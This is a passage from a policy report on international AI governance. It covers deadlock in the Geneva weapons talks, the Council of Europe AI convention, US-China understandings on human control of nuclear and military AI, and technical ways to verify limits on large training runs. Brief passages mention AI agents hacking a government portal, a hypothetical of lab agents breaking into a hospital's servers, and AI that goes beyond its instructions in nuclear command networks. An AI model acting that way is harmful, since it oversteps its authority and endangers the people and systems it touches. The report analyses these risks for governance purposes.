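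The CCW has made new law in the past 30 years, although critics often say it has not. Paul Hannon, a reader commenting on Løvold's article, wrote that it "has achieved nothing of substance since 1995". In 1996 the parties tightened the protocol on mines, and in 2003 they adopted a fifth protocol, on explosive remnants of war, which came into force in 2006. The fifth protocol requires parties to clear unexploded shells and bombs from territory they control once the fighting ends, and to record what they have fired and share the information, although it qualifies several of these duties with words such as "feasible". It is binding but does not ban a weapon, and critics would be right to say that the CCW has not outlawed a new class of weapon since 1995.

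In 2006, the CCW's Review Conference could not reach consensus on negotiating a ban on cluster munitions. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo to negotiate outside the CCW, and in May 2008 more than 100 of them adopted a ban in Dublin. States had taken a similar route to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997. No state had a veto in either process, but the United States, Russia and China did not join either treaty.

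The CCW's members kept discussing a weaker protocol on cluster munitions until 2011. That attempt collapsed when states that had accepted the full ban refused to endorse rules that would still permit many of the weapons. The consensus requirement therefore lets states block an agreement they consider too weak, as well as one they consider too strict.

Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots military powers stymie ban* (2021) proposed an independent process for autonomous weapons, and Løvold now thinks supporters have no other way forward. The General Assembly could also open negotiations by majority vote. Either route could produce a text much faster than the CCW, but probably without the countries that make most of the weapons. The United States and China seem to prefer dealing with each other directly, and Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in the week of the Geneva conference.

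### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe avoided this kind of deadlock by leaving the contested decisions to each government. Its 46 members negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Israel and Japan. The convention requires parties to make sure that AI activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people a way to complain when a system has violated their rights. Parties must also "seek to ensure" that people are told when they are dealing with an AI system, where the context makes it appropriate. The EU imposes a much stricter version of this duty on companies.

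Article 16 of the convention requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that *it considers* incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that sees nothing wrong with scanning every face in a railway station can carry out the assessment, decide against a ban and still comply.

The convention's exemptions exclude most of the subjects on the Global Call's list that concern state power. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law. It does not cover national defence, so it does not cover autonomous weapons or nuclear command. It also excludes research on unreleased systems, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. Parties may either apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures".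 They must report their actions to a conference of all the parties, which cannot impose penalties.

Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, Britain, the United States and the EU signed the convention in Vilnius on the day it opened for signature. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine were among those that signed later. By late 2025 it had 17 signatories, none of which had ratified it. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it binds nobody until then. The United States signed under Joe Biden but is unlikely to ratify under Donald Trump, whose government "totally" rejects global governance of AI.

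Once the Council of Europe convention is in force, its parties could add a red line by amendment. But an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so any party could block a ban, as Russia did in Geneva.

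## What the United States and China have agreed between themselves

No third country can stop the United States and China from making a promise to each other, whereas under the Geneva rules one delegation can keep more than a hundred others from opening treaty negotiations. Either of the two can still refuse, but a rule on frontier models would achieve little without both anyway. The two-party format also suits Trump. The day after he rejected "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen, he told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

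This convenience has drawbacks for other countries, which have no say in the wording and are not protected by the promise. Australia, for example, whose government portal OpenAI's agents hacked, has no seat in a US-China dialogue and cannot use a US-China hotline. A commitment between the two countries also does not bind the seven other states with nuclear weapons. Nor does a bilateral arrangement have a secretariat to keep it going when relations worsen. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks and cancelled several military meetings because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan.

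### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Joe Biden met Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before leaving office. According to the two governments' separate accounts of the meeting, the presidents affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing, and neither government proposed a way to check that the other was keeping its word.

The promise covers only the decision itself. Suppose software combines radar and satellite data, reports an incoming attack with 97 per cent confidence and recommends a response, and a president has ten minutes to choose. If he follows the recommendation, his country has kept its promise because a human made the decision, even though he had little to go on besides the software's output. The United States had already set a wider rule in its 2022 nuclear strategy, which requires a human "in the loop"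 for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as for carrying it out.

Biden therefore gave up nothing in Lima, and Washington gained China's endorsement of the principle. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, had publicly asked China and Russia to match the commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made. Lima brought in China but not Russia. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has called the principle an important point of convergence, even though both countries show signs of building AI more deeply into their nuclear systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

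### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but they held no second round before Biden left office. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said at the time that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. In July the talks still had no date, Quartz (2026) reported, and Beijing was working out which officials to send. China wanted technical rather than political exchanges. The two teams discussed AI in September, during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related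 issues* (2026).

After the Washington summit each government again published its own text, this time with almost identical wording. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced the same two things but called the technology AI. The texts also differ slightly on the next exchange, which the White House expected "by" November 2026 and the State Council expected "in" November.

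According to the White House, the two leaders had even agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The difference in wording is harmless as long as Washington uses the term to mean all AI. If it means what researchers mean, no existing system would qualify, and there would be no incidents to report through the channel.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear how serious an event would have to be, or what each side would tell the other. If an American laboratory's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's servers during a test, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack, but only if Washington already knew about it. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree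 to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described a broader purpose for the dialogue. He said both sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Testing models in the same way would give the two countries a basis for judging whether a system had crossed a line, which the September texts do not provide. It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the talks there as the exchange.

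### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI. In the interview, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports, he stated the rule in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
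- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different rules. If a general orders an air campaign and leaves a fleet of drones to choose its own targets for a week, he keeps the third rule, because a human launched the operation, but breaks the first every time a drone picks a target without human involvement. Whether he breaks the second depends on whether a single strike is a "major" action. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that nobody had defined that term, and that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

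The narrowest reading of the agreement is probably the correct one. That same week, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons. They would have had much less reason to do so if their government had just promised to involve a human in every military decision.

The Chinese account is different again. Global Times (2026), a state newspaper, mentions no agreement on military decisions. Citing the official news agency Xinhua, it reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is one president's recommendation, and it covers civilian AI as well as weapons.

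The two accounts do not contradict each other, since human control over all AI would include military AI. But only an American official has said that China promised not to hand major military operations to a machine. The two governments do not appear to have published a joint text on what their presidents agreed in Shenzhen about AI.

The two governments had already promised "strategic stability" in May without meaning the same thing by it, according to Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations who compared their accounts of the Beijing summit. She called this "a mutually useful ambiguity". A vague phrase lets each leader claim a success, but it is a poor basis for accusing the other of a breach.

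Vladimir Putin was in Shenzhen too, for the first summit of the American, Chinese and Russian leaders. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that, according to the White House, the three reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, and Xi proposed a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. Kang does not report anyone asking Russia to accept the Lima principle, though the summit would have been a natural occasion to do so.

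### After Shenzhen

Trump announced the "joint guardrails" on 20 November without saying what they would contain or when officials would negotiate them. He and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time since May at the G20 summit in Doral, near Miami, on 14 and 15 December, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*.

The unfinished business AsiaOne lists for that meeting is about trade, namely tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce. Washington seems to value the summit mainly for the chance to see Xi. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) described how the Americans had hollowed out the G20's own agenda. Miami is the two presidents' last scheduled chance to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing before the Global Call's deadline.

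### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

Two participants in an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue have proposed some of the missing detail. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run the dialogue, which covers AI and national security, since 2019. Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, published their proposals shortly before the September summit. The Straits Times carried Reuters' summary of the proposals.

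Both worry that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network, leaving the government under attack minutes to decide whether its rival ordered the interference. The system might instead have malfunctioned, gone beyond its instructions or been taken over by somebody else, and the government could not easily tell.

Sisson would let only humans authorize AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems, or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed two explicit red lines: AI must not decide independently to use nuclear weapons, and it must not attack nuclear command systems autonomously. He also wanted protections for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.

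The proposed red lines around nuclear systems restrict who may start an attack, so a general could still order one and have AI carry it out. This makes the proposals easier for the two militaries to accept, because neither would have to give up a weapon or a plan. It also limits what the proposals can achieve, because an attack on a nuclear command network is dangerous whoever orders it.

Jiang asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" to stop the two countries from using the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. The Geneva experts have failed for years to agree on one, but two governments might manage it, at least for a short list of nuclear systems, because they would not need to settle what the phrase means for a drone or a ship's gun.

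His third idea, a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, goes further than the September channel, which the governments have not reserved for military use. If one country's defensive software responded automatically to suspicious activity, the other might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Officials could use the hotline to explain that the operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that they were still investigating.

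Experience with the existing military hotline is discouraging. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials did not take American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon had drifted over the United States. She attributes this to a hierarchy in which nobody will speak until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Leaders could partly fix this by authorising duty officers in advance to confirm or deny an accident. The harder problem is that a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so the hotline would help most if the two sides had already agreed what evidence a caller should supply.

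Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China has an obvious office to negotiate them, the foreign ministry department that handles both arms control and AI. American AI policy is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, including the Treasury, whose secretary told the public about the Shenzhen understanding.

### Whether these understandings are red lines

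The Lima statement counts as a red line on use because the presidents attached no exceptions. However, it lacks nearly everything an examiner would need, and Bessent's account of Shenzhen has the same gaps and others.

| What a rule needs | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026, as Bessent described it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The two governments, by both accounts | The two governments, by the American account only |
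| Forbidden act | Taking the decision to use nuclear weapons out of human control | Letting AI act alone in "major" military actions |
| Definitions | None for "control" | None for "major" or "involved" |
| Evidence of a breach | None specified | None specified |
| Judge and consequence | None | None |

Such promises are the only prohibitions written specifically for AI that the United States and China have both accepted. The declarations that both signed, at Bletchley and in New Delhi, prohibit nothing. A sceptic could still say that the promises are worth no more than the UNESCO sentence against mass surveillance, which governments endorsed without changing anything.

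The Lima commitment to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons can work without verification, because a government that keeps it protects itself whether or not its rival does the same. This matters because no state will let a rival inspect its nuclear command system. There is no sign that Trump has withdrawn the commitment Biden affirmed.

The Shenzhen understanding is a weaker case than the nuclear one, because an army could win battles by breaking it. It needs definitions and checks much more, and so far only one of the two governments has said that it exists. Bessent insists that it has "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the summit, however, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, over the objections of two Chinese ministries. The presidents still met, which modestly supports his claim.

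The Lima agreement covers only the launch of nuclear weapons, which is one part of the Global Call's example on nuclear command, but it gives the campaign wording that both presidents have already accepted. A General Assembly resolution could repeat that wording and invite the other nuclear-armed states to join. The United States and China would find it awkward to vote against their own promise.

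## Checking rules on the training of large models

Unlike the US-Chinese promise about nuclear launch decisions, a limit on training large models would need checking. A government that held its companies back while its rival carried on would fall behind, so it would want evidence that the rival was complying too. Large training runs do leave more physical evidence than other AI activities.

### Why large training runs are hard to hide

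To train a frontier model, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips together for months. The chips need a large building, a cooling plant and a heavy power supply, all of which an inspector can measure. Algorithms and data are much harder to track because they take up little space, and a large electricity bill proves little because electricity has many other uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, therefore proposes that governments account for the work of AI chips. It covers "large-scale" activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months.

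The chips are scarce because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper for the Existential Risk Observatory, lists the bottlenecks. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Governments could track new chips from these factories to data centres. If that failed, they could halt production at a handful of sites.

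### A worked example

Suppose a chip performs 4×10^14 useful floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it completes 3.1×10^21 FLOP. A training run of 5×10^26 FLOP would need about 160,000 chips to finish in that time. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would need about 3,200. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the larger run draws 225 megawatts (MW) and the smaller one 4.5 MW.

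The assumed speed is reasonable. US export rules rate chips by "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers* gives TechCrunch's estimate that 12 million units equal about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 is therefore rated at about 16,000 units, or 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits. This is the theoretical maximum. The example assumes that the run achieves 40 per cent of it, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 30 per cent the larger run would need about 214,000 chips, and at 50 per cent about 129,000.

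The power figure may be a little high. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate about 10 MW for 10,000 H100s, or 1 kW each, which would lower the power draw of the two runs to about 160 MW and 3.2 MW. The difference matters little for detection.

Governments would have to choose a size above which to ban training runs, and existing proposals differ by a factor of 1,000. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the 2025 proposals from Aguirre and from Miotti and his colleagues would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP and require licences above 10^25. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of chip clusters equivalent to as few as 16 H100s.

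| Size of run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | What a satellite might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 160,000 | 160–225 MW | Large cooling towers or chiller plants |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 3.2–4.5 MW | Probably air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.3–0.45 MW | A few shipping containers with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW. They base this on software that looks for data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, of between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. That is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the pattern has a physical reason, since cooling towers pay for themselves only above 5 to 10 MW and smaller sites use equipment that is also found on hotels and supermarkets.

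Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult. At the example's speed, a hidden site of 10,000 chips would need about four years to finish a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, by which time competitors would probably have moved on. It would finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. A ban at 5×10^26 FLOP therefore looks enforceable against a single such site, but enforcing a ban at 10^25 depends on knowing where the chips are.

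### Tracking chips and inspecting data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, because developers can spread training over several sites, whereas nearly all chips pass through a narrow supply chain. The report came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later drafted the agreement with the 10^24 limit. Under its proposal, each government would declare its chips, and foreign inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Existing technology is enough for this, but governments would have to let the inspectors in.

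*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates inspections as "currently deployable", but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits would add short-notice visits, continuous monitoring and destructive tests on sample hardware. The paper cites Brundage and colleagues, who consider that level of assurance "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

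Chips already sold are harder to track than new ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. It has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips could perform the larger run in the example six times over.

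Servers in known places could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it, because no signal travels faster than light. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could send the same replies from somewhere else, so the method probably needs more secure chips than today's.

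The United States already tracks some chips for its own purposes. Its rule on remote access, issued three days before the Shenzhen summit, requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Before the rule came out, TechCrunch expected it to apply to sites with about 750 H100s or more, according to UA.News. A site with 750 H100s would use roughly 1 MW, which is too little for satellites to detect reliably, so the United States is relying on customer records.

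One current case shows how slow inspection can be when companies have not agreed to it beforehand. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Commerce agents and the Singapore police have since made on-site checks, and the Justice Department has taken over a criminal investigation that was still open in November 2026.

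Congress may go further. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee has passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported advanced chips. Senators have put a companion version into the annual defence bill. China would hardly accept this tracking as a neutral check, since its purpose is to deny China chips, and the bill would not cover chips that stay in the United States. But both countries could use the same technology to track their chips under an agreement.

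### What an inspector has to prove

Knowing where the chips are does not tell an inspector what they are doing. Baker and colleagues assume that the country under inspection, here called the host, declares what its large clusters compute. As the UN Scientific Advisory Board pointed out in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. The inspector must therefore establish four things:

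- the chips really did the work that the host declared;
- that work followed the rules;
- the declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
- the host has no undeclared data centres.

A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever of the four checks is easiest to fake, so the four together are about as likely to catch it as the weakest one alone.

Baker and colleagues drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to identify six "layers" of verification. Each layer could in principle cover all four points, so a cheat who defeated one would still face the others. They assume the opponent is a determined state that may control the chip designers, cloud companies and staff. They also take secrecy seriously, because a full declaration would include a company's model weights, training data and code, which are what a rival would most like to steal.

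#### Security features inside the chip

AI chips can record their own activity. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a certificate for each job, for instance confirming that it trained a certain model with certain code and data. The certificates could show that declarations were true and that the chips did nothing else. To deal with hidden data centres, manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed.

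Another feature, Confidential Computing, would protect the secrets. Both sides encrypt their data and agree on a program, and the chip runs only that program on the data. The inspector might learn only "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

These features offer the most detailed evidence of any layer, and versions of them already exist, but Baker and colleagues doubt that they are secure enough. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020. In 2024, by Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's comparable technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after sale. The licences also carry a political risk, because whoever issued them could shut down another country's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to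 approve a shutdown, or letting the inspector see the licences without being able to refuse one.

#### Taps on the network

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. A separate device could copy a random sample of this traffic, and a computer would compare it with the traffic that the declared job should produce. A mismatch could reveal a false declaration or an undeclared job in a known data centre. Dealing with hidden data centres would still require either tracking the chips after they leave the factory or using servers that block forbidden work.

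The most capable network taps would need access to the links between individual chips. Manufacturers often package those links with the chips, so they would have to redesign the hardware to allow access. Taps further away capture less of the traffic. Inspectors can't use encrypted traffic unless the host shares the key. Nobody has yet shown how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

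The host would worry mainly that a tap could be used to spy on it. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, open design for the taps. The host could scan every device, take some of them apart, keep them off the internet and limit how much data leaves the building.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a more recent conference paper, instead puts the tap on the link between the data centre and the outside world, where it would keep evidence of everything that passes in or out. This avoids having to reach the links between chips, but it cannot help with hidden data centres. The engineering firm Amodo writes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* that it is testing network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

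#### Power meters and repeated calculations

An inspector could also measure a cluster's total work from outside, using power meters or similar sensors, and subtract the work the host had declared to find any it had not declared. To check the declarations, the inspector would rerun random portions of the declared training on separate chips and compare the results. Extra tests would check whether the host had invented a record of training that never happened.

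Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the inspector can account for 6.5 million. At the speed used in the example above, the missing 700,000 chip-hours could hide about 10^24 FLOP of training. That would be enough to break a 10^24 limit in one month, but monthly gaps of that size would take more than 40 years to add up to 5×10^26 FLOP. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend this layer only where a fairly large margin of error is acceptable.

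One proposal for protecting secrets is to repeat the calculations on a small "trusted cluster." The inspector's staff would own and operate the computers, while the host's guards would control the room and check what leaves it. The two sides would need such clusters, tamper-proof enclosures and many sensors.

Several researchers tested parts of this layer in 2026. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single H200 GPU hosted by Amodo. He taught a program to recognise only the permitted activity (idling and answering users' requests) and flag anything else. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods containing forbidden training, including training he had disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

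This is a very good result for one chip, but if 160,000 chips each produced false alarms at that rate, the inspector would receive about 18,000 an hour. A real training run would set off thousands of probes together, so the inspector could probably distinguish it from false alarms, but Kimpson did not test this.

The method also depends on the operator running only normal activity during the initial calibration recording. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trained a model during part of that recording, the program could learn to accept some hidden training and raise no alarm. In one test, 90 seconds of training mixed into 28 minutes of calibration data was enough. The inspector could not discover the fault by running ordinary training as a check, because the program still flagged ordinary training.

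A single meter for a whole building would be much simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for the rhythm of training, in which chips alternate about once a second between calculating at high power and exchanging data at low power. In simulated power readings, the program found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. Of eight ways of hiding the rhythm, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step worked, and the program still caught at least 87 per cent of those runs within a day.

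That disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train a small model to the same standard. If the same were true at full scale, the 160,000-chip run would need 310,000 to 590,000 chips, which would make it easier to find by other means. The authors acknowledge that they had no measurements from a real data centre and that other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trigger the program.

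Both experiments detect training, but the accounting method requires a count of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a cautious upper bound on that count, but describes how tightly power readings can limit it as an open question. The method of repeating calculations has improved more clearly. Inspectors used to accept approximate matches because different chips round numbers differently, and an operator could use that tolerance to cheat. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced language-model outputs exactly on different kinds of Nvidia chip. His method requires detailed information about how the operator ran the model, and it covers a model's answers, not its training.

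#### Whistleblowers

Developing a large model takes many people, and a whistleblower could expose a false declaration, a forbidden model or a secret data centre. By Baker and colleagues' count, the papers describing GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini name 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors. An agreement could let staff see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person, and it could pay rewards for reports of violations.

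Governments could set up such a programme quickly, since it needs no new technology. To protect secrets, staff would report only to the inspectors, and only on agreed subjects. But a state could evade the programme by involving only a few loyal people in a violation and watching them closely. This will become easier as AI takes over more of the work of building AI.

#### Interviews

Inspectors could also question staff who do not want to reveal anything, and look for contradictions in their answers. Interviews could produce evidence on all four points and are about as easy to start as a whistleblower programme. Agreed limits on the questions would protect trade secrets. It is unclear how often well-prepared employees could lie successfully. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

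#### National intelligence

Spies, intercepted messages and hacking can reveal any kind of violation, and unlike the other layers they do not require the host's consent. Intelligence agencies already provide this layer in some form. They can hardly be expected to respect the host's secrets, but Baker and colleagues would leave espionage to national agencies instead of an international inspectorate to avoid putting those secrets at greater risk.

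The evidence is hard to share. An agency that revealed how it had found a hidden data centre might lose its source, but if it kept its method secret, a third country would have to trust its word. Small states would mostly depend on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States.

### How the MIRI report differs

Scher and Thiergart organise their report around three goals: locating chips, ruling out a large training run on known chips, and making sure test results come from the right model. They expect physical access to substitute for many technologies that do not exist yet. Baker and colleagues also rely on people for quick results, but put more weight on redundancy and protecting secrets. Scher and Thiergart's approach is more practical in an emergency, but a government would probably give up less under Baker and colleagues' scheme.

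Some of Scher and Thiergart's methods would prevent training instead of detecting it. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A model could still answer questions, because text takes up very little data. Training would stall, because at each step the chips have to share a correction for every weight in the model. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, that is about two terabytes. This would need only minor modifications to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But developers are working on ways to train with less communication, which would weaken the limit.

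They also favour attaching a secure processor to each chip, a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). The processor could copy parts of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips it can connect to. An enclosure might destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues treat FlexHEGs as a form of network tap and are more cautious, because the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

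Scher and Thiergart's 2024 report now looks slightly too pessimistic about power readings. They expected that classifying a chip's activity by its power use would be difficult against a determined state. The 2026 experiments suggest that it can work against several disguises, though nobody has yet tried it against an operator who adapts to the detector.

### Time and money

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements "even if it is needed very soon", given enough political will and access. They also say that the vast majority of the methods need years of research and development, so verifying an agreement soon would depend on using inspections in place of the missing technology. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that checking rules on AI in data centres could be possible within a few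 years with serious effort. Baker and colleagues give no date for the technical layers of verification, which a cheat could probably defeat until research has advanced substantially.

All of these estimates run past the Global Call's deadline of 31 December, and a FlexHEG finished two years from now would also miss Guterres's November 2027 date for a global framework. An agreement signed before then would have to begin with inspectors, cameras and whistleblowers. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's scientific advisers suggested a similar order, tracking compute first and adding hardware later.

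The costs depend mainly on whether existing chips have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Fitting sensors or taps to existing chips should be much cheaper, but one device per chip would mean making and installing millions of them. Using one per server rack would require far fewer, but the margin of error would be larger.

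Research funding has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEGs in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. Work has picked up since then. Besides its own rack, Amodo describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification systems on H100 servers and publishes both failures and successes. Both companies build verification technology, so their optimism is unsurprising, but having an outside team control the test plan is a good safeguard against bias.

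The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have not announced a joint pilot. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. The researchers warn that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and the involvement of public authorities.

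### What compute checks cannot settle

Better sensors would not solve the problem of scattered chips. Scher and Thiergart worry that a state could combine many sites of around 5,000 chips, each too small to attract attention. Inspectors would then have to monitor fairly small data centres, which would cost more and intrude more on ordinary business. Baker and colleagues think that tracking chips from the factory and encouraging whistleblowers would still work against scattered sites. Neither method would help much if consumer graphics cards became good enough to train large models, although a network of thousands of them would probably involve many accomplices.

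The number of chips needed to train a model with a given ability also falls over time. If better algorithms halved it every year, a model that takes 3,200 chips today would take 400 in three years, even without faster chips. A fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models. Lowering it would cover more companies and increasingly require inspecting sites that nobody can find from outside. Governments could slow the decline by limiting chip production or some kinds of research, but that would be a much bigger intervention than banning a few large training runs. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to watch the newest models and give governments time to prepare defences before others catch up, and do not expect it to hold back a given ability forever.

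Governments could measure training compute perfectly and still not know what a model can do. An inspector might prove that a developer used less than 10^25 FLOP, for example, but not know whether the model can help make a pathogen. Further training can improve a finished model with a fraction of the original compute, which is why Scher, Abecassis and colleagues included a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for it. Someone who steals a model's weights can also use the model without training it.

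None of the Global Call's examples mentions the size of a training run. Compute checks could still make sure that developers declare every large model and that the model they submit for testing is the one they run, since the test would otherwise mean nothing. Governments would also need a good test, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the Scher and Thiergart report, published in March, still describes evaluating what frontier models can do as a difficult problem.

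## Checking rules on how AI is used and how it behaves

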